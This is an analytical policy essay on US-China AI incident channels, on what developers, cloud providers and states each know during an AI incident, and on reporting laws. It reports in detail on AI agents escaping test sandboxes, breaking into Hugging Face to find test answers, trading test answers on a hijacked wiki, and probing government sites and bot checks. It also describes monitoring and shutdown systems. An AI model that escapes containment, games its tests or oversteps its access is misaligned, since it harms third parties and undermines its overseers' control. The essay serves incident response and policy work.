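# The role of frontier AI developers in crisis communication between states

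## Incident channels between states and the place of companies in them

Crisis communication between states is the exchange of urgent messages by which governments try to keep an accident or misunderstanding from growing into a conflict. Some of these messages go through incident channels, which are agreed lines, with named contacts and procedures, that one government uses to warn another that something dangerous has happened. The best-known channels date from the Cold War and concern nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for artificial intelligence (AI). AI incidents involve a new party, the frontier AI developers. These are the companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Moonshot. When one of their models causes harm in another country, the company usually knows more about it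 than any government.

Such lines are modelled on the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Both governments learned from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that ordinary diplomatic messages travelled too slowly for the nuclear age, and in 1963 they signed an agreement to set up a direct line between the two capitals. Leaders later used it to try to calm the Six Day War and the crisis over Afghanistan (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

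States that have a hotline still need to agree on what to use it for. Washington and Moscow addressed this only in 1971, in an agreement that emphasized notifying each other of nuclear weapons accidents and also covered warnings of planned missile launches. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008. In 2020, the US side reportedly used the military link to reassure the Chinese military after American officials learned that it feared a surprise attack. But Ruhl writes that Beijing has ignored such lines in other crises, including the 2023 spy balloon affair. The value of hotlines is hard to judge because governments classify most of the communication over them.

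In this section, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Reporting means telling an authority about an incident because a law or contract requires it. Notification means warning another state or an affected party, whether or not any law requires it. A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, and whose orders it must chiefly obey. An affected state is any other state whose people or systems the incident harms or threatens. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions an episode in June 2026 in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. In that case, the home government was that of the United States and the affected state was Australia.

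### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On 20 September 2026, four days before Xi Jinping was due at the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he presented this as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty. Greer said that the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. China's official account of the talks listed AI among the subjects but did not address the proposal.

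Companies appear once in Stanciuc's account. Nikkei had reported earlier that month that the United States intended to ask laboratories on both sides to share threat information. If the governments had agreed to that, the developers would have been part of the arrangement from the start. The wording on AI that the two governments published a few days later contains no such provision.

The Chinese version of that wording is one short point, the seventh of eight, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It sets up a dialogue in which the two countries are to discuss AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and provides for a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House version is almost the same sentence by sentence, but it uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, and schedules the next exchange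 "by" November.

The difference in name is probably harmless. Super intelligence is President Trump's preferred word for AI, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions and treats the terms as synonyms. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, though the Chinese text keeps the old one. The word "incident", which both versions use, is more awkward. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not say what would count as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is not clear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. Bessent's proposal had at least contained a threshold, the national security event, but it is unclear whether the negotiators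 dropped it or postponed it.

China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place within the economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so the officials who know the issue best are finance and trade officials. The armed forces have a separate track. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports, alongside the AI channel, a promise from the same summit that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. An AI incident with a military element could therefore fall under either channel, and no public text divides the work between them.

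The governments also described the dialogue's purpose differently. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue mechanisms and jointly prevent misuse and abuse of the technology. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". That position limits how far the American side might let the channel grow into a standing institution.

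### Bessent's November remarks and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Bessent said the coming meeting of the two presidents in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries the Reuters report of the speech, says Bessent expected an exchange of best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command. Under the agreement as Bessent described it, each government would have a direct channel for warning the other of serious incidents. This description added the words "direct" and "serious" to the September text, but still gave no test for whether an incident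 was serious.

On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its reading matches what Stan and Berkowitz wrote in September. It also noted that China's public summary did not list the work on pre-release testing and human control that Bessent had described, so for now those items remain American expectations.

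Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi said that the two countries should step up contacts and coordination on AI, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the earlier summits and reports no addition to it in Shenzhen. A consultant Ng interviewed thought both sides might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade.

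The only new result on AI concerned its military use. Back in Washington on 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports this at length but does not mention the incident channel. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had yet explained how the military understanding would work.

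As far as public reports show, the Shenzhen meeting did not settle staffing or thresholds and gave companies no role. It is also unclear from the reports whether the meeting counted as the exchange promised for November in the September text. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December 2026, the channel exists only as an agreement to create one, and public documents list no contact for it.

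### Who holds the facts

Even if governments filled these gaps, they would face a difficulty that Washington and Moscow did not have. The state owned its nuclear weapons, so if one went missing or caught fire, the first people to know were under the state's orders. The government could make them report, decide what to tell the other side, and send someone to secure the weapon. Frontier AI models belong to private companies, which keep the records of what a model did and at whose request, and have the means of stopping it. Some of those records and means may lie with a cloud provider, which rents out the computers that developers use to train or run their models. A government must therefore learn of an incident from a company before it can warn another government.

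Ruhl's 2024 proposal contains one case of each kind. In the first, an American autonomous system loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military tells the Chinese military that the system's actions are unintended. The state sending the message owns the machine, as in 1971. In the second, China learns that the leading civilian laboratory of a third country has trained a system that is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing may have only minutes to respond. A hotline would let them talk at once, but unless the laboratory has told one of them what is happening, they could share little beyond what each can see from outside.

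Outside observers may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed which incidents call for a warning or how each side should react to one, so a technical event could be mistaken for an attack. If an agent built on an American company's model got into a Chinese government network, a malfunction, a criminal customer and an intelligence operation might look much alike to the network's defenders. The company's records could help distinguish them. Without those records, the US government could only deny having ordered the intrusion, and Beijing would expect that denial whether or not it was true.

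The same holds in the other direction. On 20 November Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. If such an attack hit American systems, the United States would be the affected state, Beijing would be the home government, and a Chinese developer might have the useful facts.

The published wording on the channel does not cover how fast the facts of an incident would get from a company's engineers to the official at the American end. The September passages on AI name only two countries, and EconoTimes paraphrases Treasury Secretary Bessent as speaking of a government giving notice of a serious incident involving "its" models. Bessent plainly knows that the models belong to companies. In May 2026, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said that the US government was consulting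 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and called them "very good partners". Those remarks describe a working relationship but do not address how quickly the companies would report an incident.

The missing threshold is harder to write for the same reason. A company's engineers may see within minutes that a model has done something it should not have, but they are poorly placed to judge whether this is a national security event for China or the United States. Officials can judge that, but only after the engineers have told them.

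### The path of a warning

Any warning about an AI incident has to pass through five stages, and delay can arise at each.

1. Detecting: someone, most often at the company, notices that a model, or a person using it, is causing or threatening harm.
2. Deciding to tell: the people who know about the event judge whether it is serious enough to pass on, and to whom.
3. Sending: the message goes out, over a line that the recipient will recognise.
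4. Receiving and checking: someone at the other end reads the message and makes sure that it is genuine and accurate.
5. Acting: the affected state protects its systems, asks for the model to be stopped, or holds back from treating the event as an attack.

The gaps in the US-China channel affect different stages of this path. Without a threshold for alerts, each government would take longer to decide whether to tell the other, and without named staff, both would be slower to send and receive alerts. They also have no understanding of what should follow an alert, so they might have to improvise the last stage. Detection happens largely inside companies, so it falls outside the channel.

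A warning can take three routes from the company to the affected state. In a relayed warning, the company tells its home government, which then tells the affected state, over an incident channel if the two states have one. In a direct warning, the company contacts the affected state itself. The company can also tell a shared body that several states or companies have set up beforehand to receive such warnings and pass them to whoever needs them.

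## What AI developers and cloud providers can see and do during an incident

In an AI incident, at least four parties each know some of the facts: the developer, the cloud provider, the affected state and the home government. A warning from any of them can include only what the sender knows at the time. They also have different means of stopping the harm, and the party that knows what is happening may not be able to stop it.

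### What each party knows

The developer sees the most of any party if people use the model through its own service. Its logs contain users' prompts and the model's answers, as well as any commands the model issued while working as an agent (carrying out a task over many steps with software tools). The developer also has account data such as names, payment details and network addresses. It has the records of its own training runs and tests, and it holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It can also see attacks on several victims at once. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool against around thirty organisations, each of which could see only the attack on itself.

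A developer can see less when another company stands between it and the user. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers from inference providers, which host and run models, and from deployers, which offer them to the public. It recommends that governments require each of them to secure the systems it controls. In an incident that starts in a deployer's product, the developer may see the deployer's account but not the individual user.

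Cloud providers know who rents their machines, how much computing power each customer uses and where the network traffic goes. They often cannot see what a customer is doing on the machines, because the customer encrypts its work or the contract bars the provider from looking. The customer may also not be the party behind an attack. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and launched an attack from it. Modal's chief technology officer said that the platform itself was intact and that the customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If a government had asked Modal who rented the machine, it would have been given the name of that customer, who was not behind the attack.

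The affected state can see damage to its own systems and knows best what those systems are for, but it usually cannot tell which model was involved or who was running it. Sometimes it sees no sign of an incident. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had got out of a test environment and reached real systems. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to the newspaper report 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

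A developer's home government knows what companies tell it and what its intelligence services collect. Governments can also learn about a model by running it themselves. OpenAI reported in a post on outside testing that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet during one of the institute's exercises. In that case, a foreign government had first-hand evidence about an American model.

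| Party | Usually knows | Usually cannot see | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developer | What the model did, for which account, in which test or training run | Damage at the other end, and how much it matters | Suspend an account, halt a job, withdraw a model |
| Cloud provider | Who rents the machines, how much computing they use, where traffic goes | The content of the work, or an intruder on a customer's machine | Cut off a customer, switch off machines |
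| Affected state | Damage to its own systems, and what depends on them | Which model it was, who ran it, whether anyone intended harm | Block traffic, replace passwords, disconnect systems |
| Home government | What companies report, and intelligence | Whatever neither source supplies | Press or order a company to act, warn the affected state |

### The Hugging Face incident

The best documented case of facts split in this way began inside OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release, could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the test machines from the internet. Agents running on the models got out through a flaw in internal software. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets,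 might have the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to look for them. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July in its technical report on the incident.

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion first. On 16 July the company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system and said that the company had informed law enforcement but did not yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

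On 19 July an alert at OpenAI pointed to odd activity inside its research network, but staff saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and access keys) among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies compared findings and concluded that they were probably looking at the same event. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

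It therefore took a week after the intrusion ended before anyone could name the source. Hugging Face had a record of the attack and a clue to where it came from, while OpenAI had the logs needed to explain it. Both are American companies with an existing business relationship, so they could simply talk to each other. If the servers had belonged to a foreign ministry, its officials might have hesitated to tell an American company which of their passwords the attackers had taken, and a lawyer at the company might have been reluctant to request that information.

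The delay at OpenAI had started earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent accessing the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders took the internal software offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of what the agents were doing, and the company could have responded earlier. In terms of the five stages of a warning, the company had detected something well before the break-in but lost most of the time judging whether the event was serious.

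OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, two research groups and the affected companies, but no government. The authorities first heard from the victim, Hugging Face, which could not yet tell them whose models were responsible. For several days, investigators had a complaint about an attack by an unknown party, when the cause was an accident at a well-known company. If the complaint had crossed a border, a government might have spent those days looking for a hostile state. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, since its chief executive believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

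Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to analyze the log of the attack, which had more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked it because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished in hours what they said would usually take days, without sending any stolen credentials outside the company.

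OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account that, after the incident, it had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. An affected state that depends on foreign commercial models could meet the same refusals in the first hours of an incident, perhaps from the company whose model caused the damage. To avoid this, it would need to arrange such access in advance or, as Hugging Face recommends, have a capable model of its own ready to run.

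### Activity that outsiders found first

Hugging Face knew that something had broken in. In other cases from 2026, people with no special access made the activity public, rather than the developer or the site's owner. In early September, researchers reported roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, which AI agents had been using as a message board to trade answers to a test. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers took some of the evidence to mean that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI knew about the activity for weeks without telling anyone outside the company.

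Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how a group of volunteers then traced likely activity to at least 14 websites by searching for odd names and phrases that the agents reused. Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI models, searched public records more systematically. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a service that scans web pages on request, which agents had been using to reach pages they could not open directly.

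The Transluce researchers found agent activity going back at least to 6 March 2026, about two months before the earliest case then known. They also found three attempts in May and June to break into providers of public data, one of them an Australian government institute for health statistics. By comparing targets, methods and timing, they connected the Australian attempt and one other to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. None of the three attempts seems to have succeeded, but the public records are too incomplete for the researchers to rule out a break-in.

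A week later the team published a second set of cases in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). They reported that on 17 June agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude attempt to get past its filters. The agents were apparently looking up school statistics for a web-search test. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Transluce informed the department on 25 September, 100 days later, and the department replied that it had seen no effect on its services.

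In the Canadian case, the team found 899 requests to the national library and archives, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers did not confidently attribute the requests to the company. Canada could therefore learn from a research group that an agent had probed a federal website without learning whose agent it was.

Outside investigators can be fast once they know what to look for. The forensics firm Asymmetric Security began work only days before it published, and reported that OpenAI's agents had taken data, most of it public, from 55 websites between March and September. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) lists the International Energy Agency and the FBI's crime statistics site among them. But these investigators all worked months late and from traces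 that happened to be public. They could show that something had occurred, and sometimes whose agents were probably responsible, but not why an agent had done it or whether it was still running, which an affected state would want to know first. Even so, a channel that accepts warnings only from governments would have excluded the only party that came forward with evidence.

### When the weights are public

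In the cases so far, the developer had logs, even when it read them late. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines, so nobody holds central records of its use. The developer has no account to suspend and cannot recall the copies. The same is true of stolen weights.

Whoever operates the copy then has the useful facts. If the operator rents computers, the cloud provider is the most promising source because it knows the customer's name and something about the traffic. If the operator owns the computers, only intelligence or police work will uncover those facts. The developer can still explain how the model tends to behave and what signs it leaves, but independent experts who have downloaded the same weights can work out much of this themselves.

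It can be hard to establish whether an open model is involved. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face considered two explanations, a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving and an open model with no restrictions. The attack actually came from an unreleased model and a commercial one in a company's own test. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a case for October in which agents searched historical newspapers through the same scanning service, and it records both the model and the operator as unknown. Another entry names several models, including the Chinese GLM and MiniMax series and the American Grok 4.5. Agents running on them had tried to get around the US Environmental Protection Agency's registration and bot checks during public benchmark runs, but Transluce did not establish that any had succeeded.

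This limits what a state can expect from a developer on the other side. If the attackers Bessent spoke of in November reached a Chinese model through its developer's own service, the company, contacted through Beijing, could provide an account name and stop the attack. If they had downloaded the model, the company could offer little help, and the US government would do better to find out whose computers were running it. An affected state that suspects a company of not fully cooperating should check whether the attackers used the company's service or downloaded the model.

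### Who can stop a model

The available actions differ in how much they disrupt beyond the incident. Suspending an account affects one customer. Halting a training run or a test affects only the developer, which loses some time and money. Withdrawing a released model affects everyone who uses it, possibly including hospitals and ministries in the country that asked for the withdrawal. When a cloud provider cuts off a customer, it stops everything the customer runs, harmful or not. If the customer is an innocent victim, as Modal's customer was, the attack can move to another machine.

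OpenAI took longer to stop the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion than to stop the test. It ended the active test runs soon after the alert, and on 20 July it began blocking the test from running at all. It reported that all jobs using that family of models were shut down by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. If a foreign government had asked on 20 July whether the danger was over, OpenAI could have truthfully said yes about the test, but the model still had not been fully shut down.

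Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set a faster standard in August. Monitoring tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff were then to pause the run unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The next serious test of these procedures came on 20 September, the day Bessent proposed the incident channel to He Lifeng. A research model training on a search task was supposed to access only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and training ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

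OpenAI made the escape public on 25 September and announced that it was pausing all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company explained that its case for the safety of its training had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. ChatGPT and the other public services kept running. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the stronger defences with which the company was resuming training. They included new offline environments, and OpenAI had used its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

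No public report names a government that OpenAI told of the escape before it published its account. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), published on 26 September, reports that the company did warn US federal agencies about separate incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. The article does not give the dates of those warnings. Australian authorities learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal in June. A foreign government could have read about the escape on OpenAI's website five days later. The delay did little harm because the model had reached nothing more sensitive than a chatbot, but a government following the pause from abroad would have had no way to ask how far the model had got.

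OpenAI now also has a central system for stopping models. OpenAI says in *Control Room* that it tracks every job that runs a model on its research computers and can halt the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. This addresses the failure of 20 September, when the alert worked but the models were not shut down. However, the 35 seconds start only after the decision to intervene, which took weeks in June and July. The system also covers only research jobs, so it would not stop a customer from misusing a released model or halt a copy running on someone else's computers.

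An affected state can defend its own systems, but it cannot operate any of these controls itself and has to ask the company or the company's home government to do so. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill on 23 July that would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Under such a law, asking the US government might be a foreign government's quickest option, at least when the company is unwilling to act.

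### A usable first warning

A first warning has to go out before anyone knows all the facts, so it should be short and state what is still unknown. The following example adapts the Hugging Face case, supposing that the servers belonged to a foreign government and that OpenAI sent the warning on the evening of 20 July. The wording is invented, but the facts are roughly those the company had that day.

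| Item | Entry | Who could fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, both in an internal test with reduced safeguards | Developer |
| Cause | The models acted without instructions to attack you. No customer was involved. | Developer; the home government can add that it ordered no operation |
| Time | We found the link today. The activity began some days ago. Exact times will follow. | Developer; affected state, for times on its own systems |
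| Systems touched | Credentials for your service, listed separately. The agents also used an account at another company for storage. | Developer; cloud provider, for rented machines; affected state, for damage |
| Still running? | We have stopped the test. Other jobs using the research model are still running and we are checking them. | Developer |
| Unknown | Whether data left your network, whether the agents left themselves a way back in, and whether they reached other services | Developer and affected state together |
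| Importance | Left blank | Affected state |
| Request | Replace the listed credentials, keep all logs, and send us the times and addresses you have recorded. | Developer |
| Whom to call | A named security officer at OpenAI, on a number that someone answers day and night, and a contact at the home government who can confirm that the message is genuine | Developer and home government |

Only the developer could have filled in the lines on the model and on whether it was still running. Those two lines would have changed the recipient's behaviour most, because the recipient would have seen an accident, with someone to call about it, rather than an attack by an unknown enemy. The home government's contribution is small but hard to replace, since a company cannot speak for its country's intelligence services. If an open model had been running on rented computers, the developer could at most have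 described the model, and the cloud provider would have had to say whether it was still running.

The line stating what is unknown protects both the sender and the recipient. On 20 July, OpenAI could not have said how far the agents had got, and an early reassurance might have led the recipient to stop investigating.

### How far to trust the company's account

The recipient of such a warning has to consider the sender's interests. A company that admits to an incident may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it is tempted to disclose little. The Hugging Face case led to a Senate inquiry into OpenAI. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the intrusion, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). In one of them, OpenAI said it had found no other activity of comparable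 severity or scale. That may well have been true, but a reader could easily have missed how many lesser incidents the statement did not cover. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

The independent review also had limits. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the models' behaviour. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation (METR, 2026). Outsiders have therefore checked the models' behaviour more thoroughly than the company's response, and a foreign government would need to know about both.

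Companies do come forward, but mostly at a time of their choosing and after the danger has passed. Anthropic searched its old records and told two companies about intrusions they might never have discovered. OpenAI's technical report eventually set out the company's missed signals in embarrassing detail. For an incident channel, when companies disclose matters more than how candid they eventually are.

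Even a company that intends to report incidents may not recognise one. The agents that tried to break into the Australian health institute were doing an ordinary task, looking up data. In a developer's logs this would look like one of millions of search tasks, one that had gone badly, but to Australia it was an attempted intrusion into a government system by a foreign company's software. An engineer in San Francisco is unlikely to know which foreign websites belong to a government, or which of them are connected to something sensitive.

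A developer could get around this by warning a government whenever an agent did something unsanctioned on one of that government's addresses, however trivial the result. Engineers would then not have to make a judgment they are badly placed to make. But in the summer of 2026 this policy would have produced many warnings, most of them about agents collecting public statistics too aggressively, and officials would have had to pick out the serious ones.

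## Whom a company must tell under present law

Recent laws require frontier AI developers to report incidents so that regulators can supervise them. Each law sets a deadline and names the office to notify, which almost always belongs to the jurisdiction that passed the law. A developer may therefore have to report the same event to California and the European Union, and from January 2027 to New York, but not to the US federal government or the country where the damage happened.

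### California and New York

The main American law in force is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
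- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. The law reserves this term for single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

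These thresholds are high. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it, although other governments would badly want to know. The Hugging Face break-in injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the clause on deception might still apply, and lawyers could dispute whether an agent that escapes through a software flaw has deceived anybody. OpenAI may well have had no duty to report the break-in to California.

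The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be "any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction". The text does not require that authority to be American. If a developer lost control of a model that had already injured people in Lisbon and was endangering more, it could tell the Portuguese emergency services and argue that it had complied. It could make the same argument if it called the FBI instead. This is the closest American law comes to a duty to warn abroad, and the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a model that threatens lives but has not yet hurt anyone.

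The report can be very short. California's form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer need not say whether the model is still running or which countries it has reached.

The emergency office and the state's attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but they have no duty to do so. Foreign governments are not on the list. Before sharing a report, the two offices must consider trade secrets, the developer's security and national security. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law, so a foreign embassy could not get one by filing a request. The embassy could report an incident itself, because members of the public can, but it would have no right to a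 reply.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they disclose a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An engineer who called an affected state after managers refused to would need protection from another law.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty.

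New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses most of California's definitions but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If there is an imminent risk to life, they must also report to a suitable police or public safety agency within 24 hours, as in California.

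The more useful difference is when the reporting period starts. In New York, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. If the signals that OpenAI missed in early July 2026 had concerned an incident serious enough to qualify, New York could have argued that the period had already started. Under California's wording, a company could more easily reply that it had not yet discovered an incident.

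The New York office may share reports with other government agencies at its discretion. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office can also write further rules. The clause on this power, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), mentions plans and protocols for sharing information after a critical safety incident. The office could perhaps use this power to make developers prepare a list of foreign contacts, though the clause does not mention other countries.

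### The federal position

No federal AI statute requires a developer to report an incident. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mainly with the period before a model's release. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It disclaims any mandatory licensing or permit requirement.

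The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and the government can voluntarily coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. A developer whose model found a flaw in widely used software could report it there, but the order provides no comparable procedure for a developer whose model has broken into a computer system.

The other federal link is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main technical contact with frontier developers. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to set standards for responding to AI incidents. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that CAISI also has agreements with major American developers to evaluate models before release. Because of these agreements, an engineer who needs to report an incident probably knows whom to call in Washington. But the agreements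 are voluntary and concern testing, so they do not legally require developers to tell CAISI about an incident, let alone by a deadline.

In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), at a cost of $10–25 million a year. They chose NIST because it works closely with companies but does not regulate them, and they expected companies to be more open if the hub kept sensitive details confidential. A pending House bill would similarly have NIST run a voluntary programme and a national database for AI flaws and failures (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*).

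A different bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make reporting compulsory. Reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the deadline would be 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier bill, and that three of the four events that trigger a report would not require any harm. The bill would cover far more of the events of summer 2026 than SB 53 does. It would also give the federal government a legal right to information it now receives when companies volunteer it or California chooses to share it.

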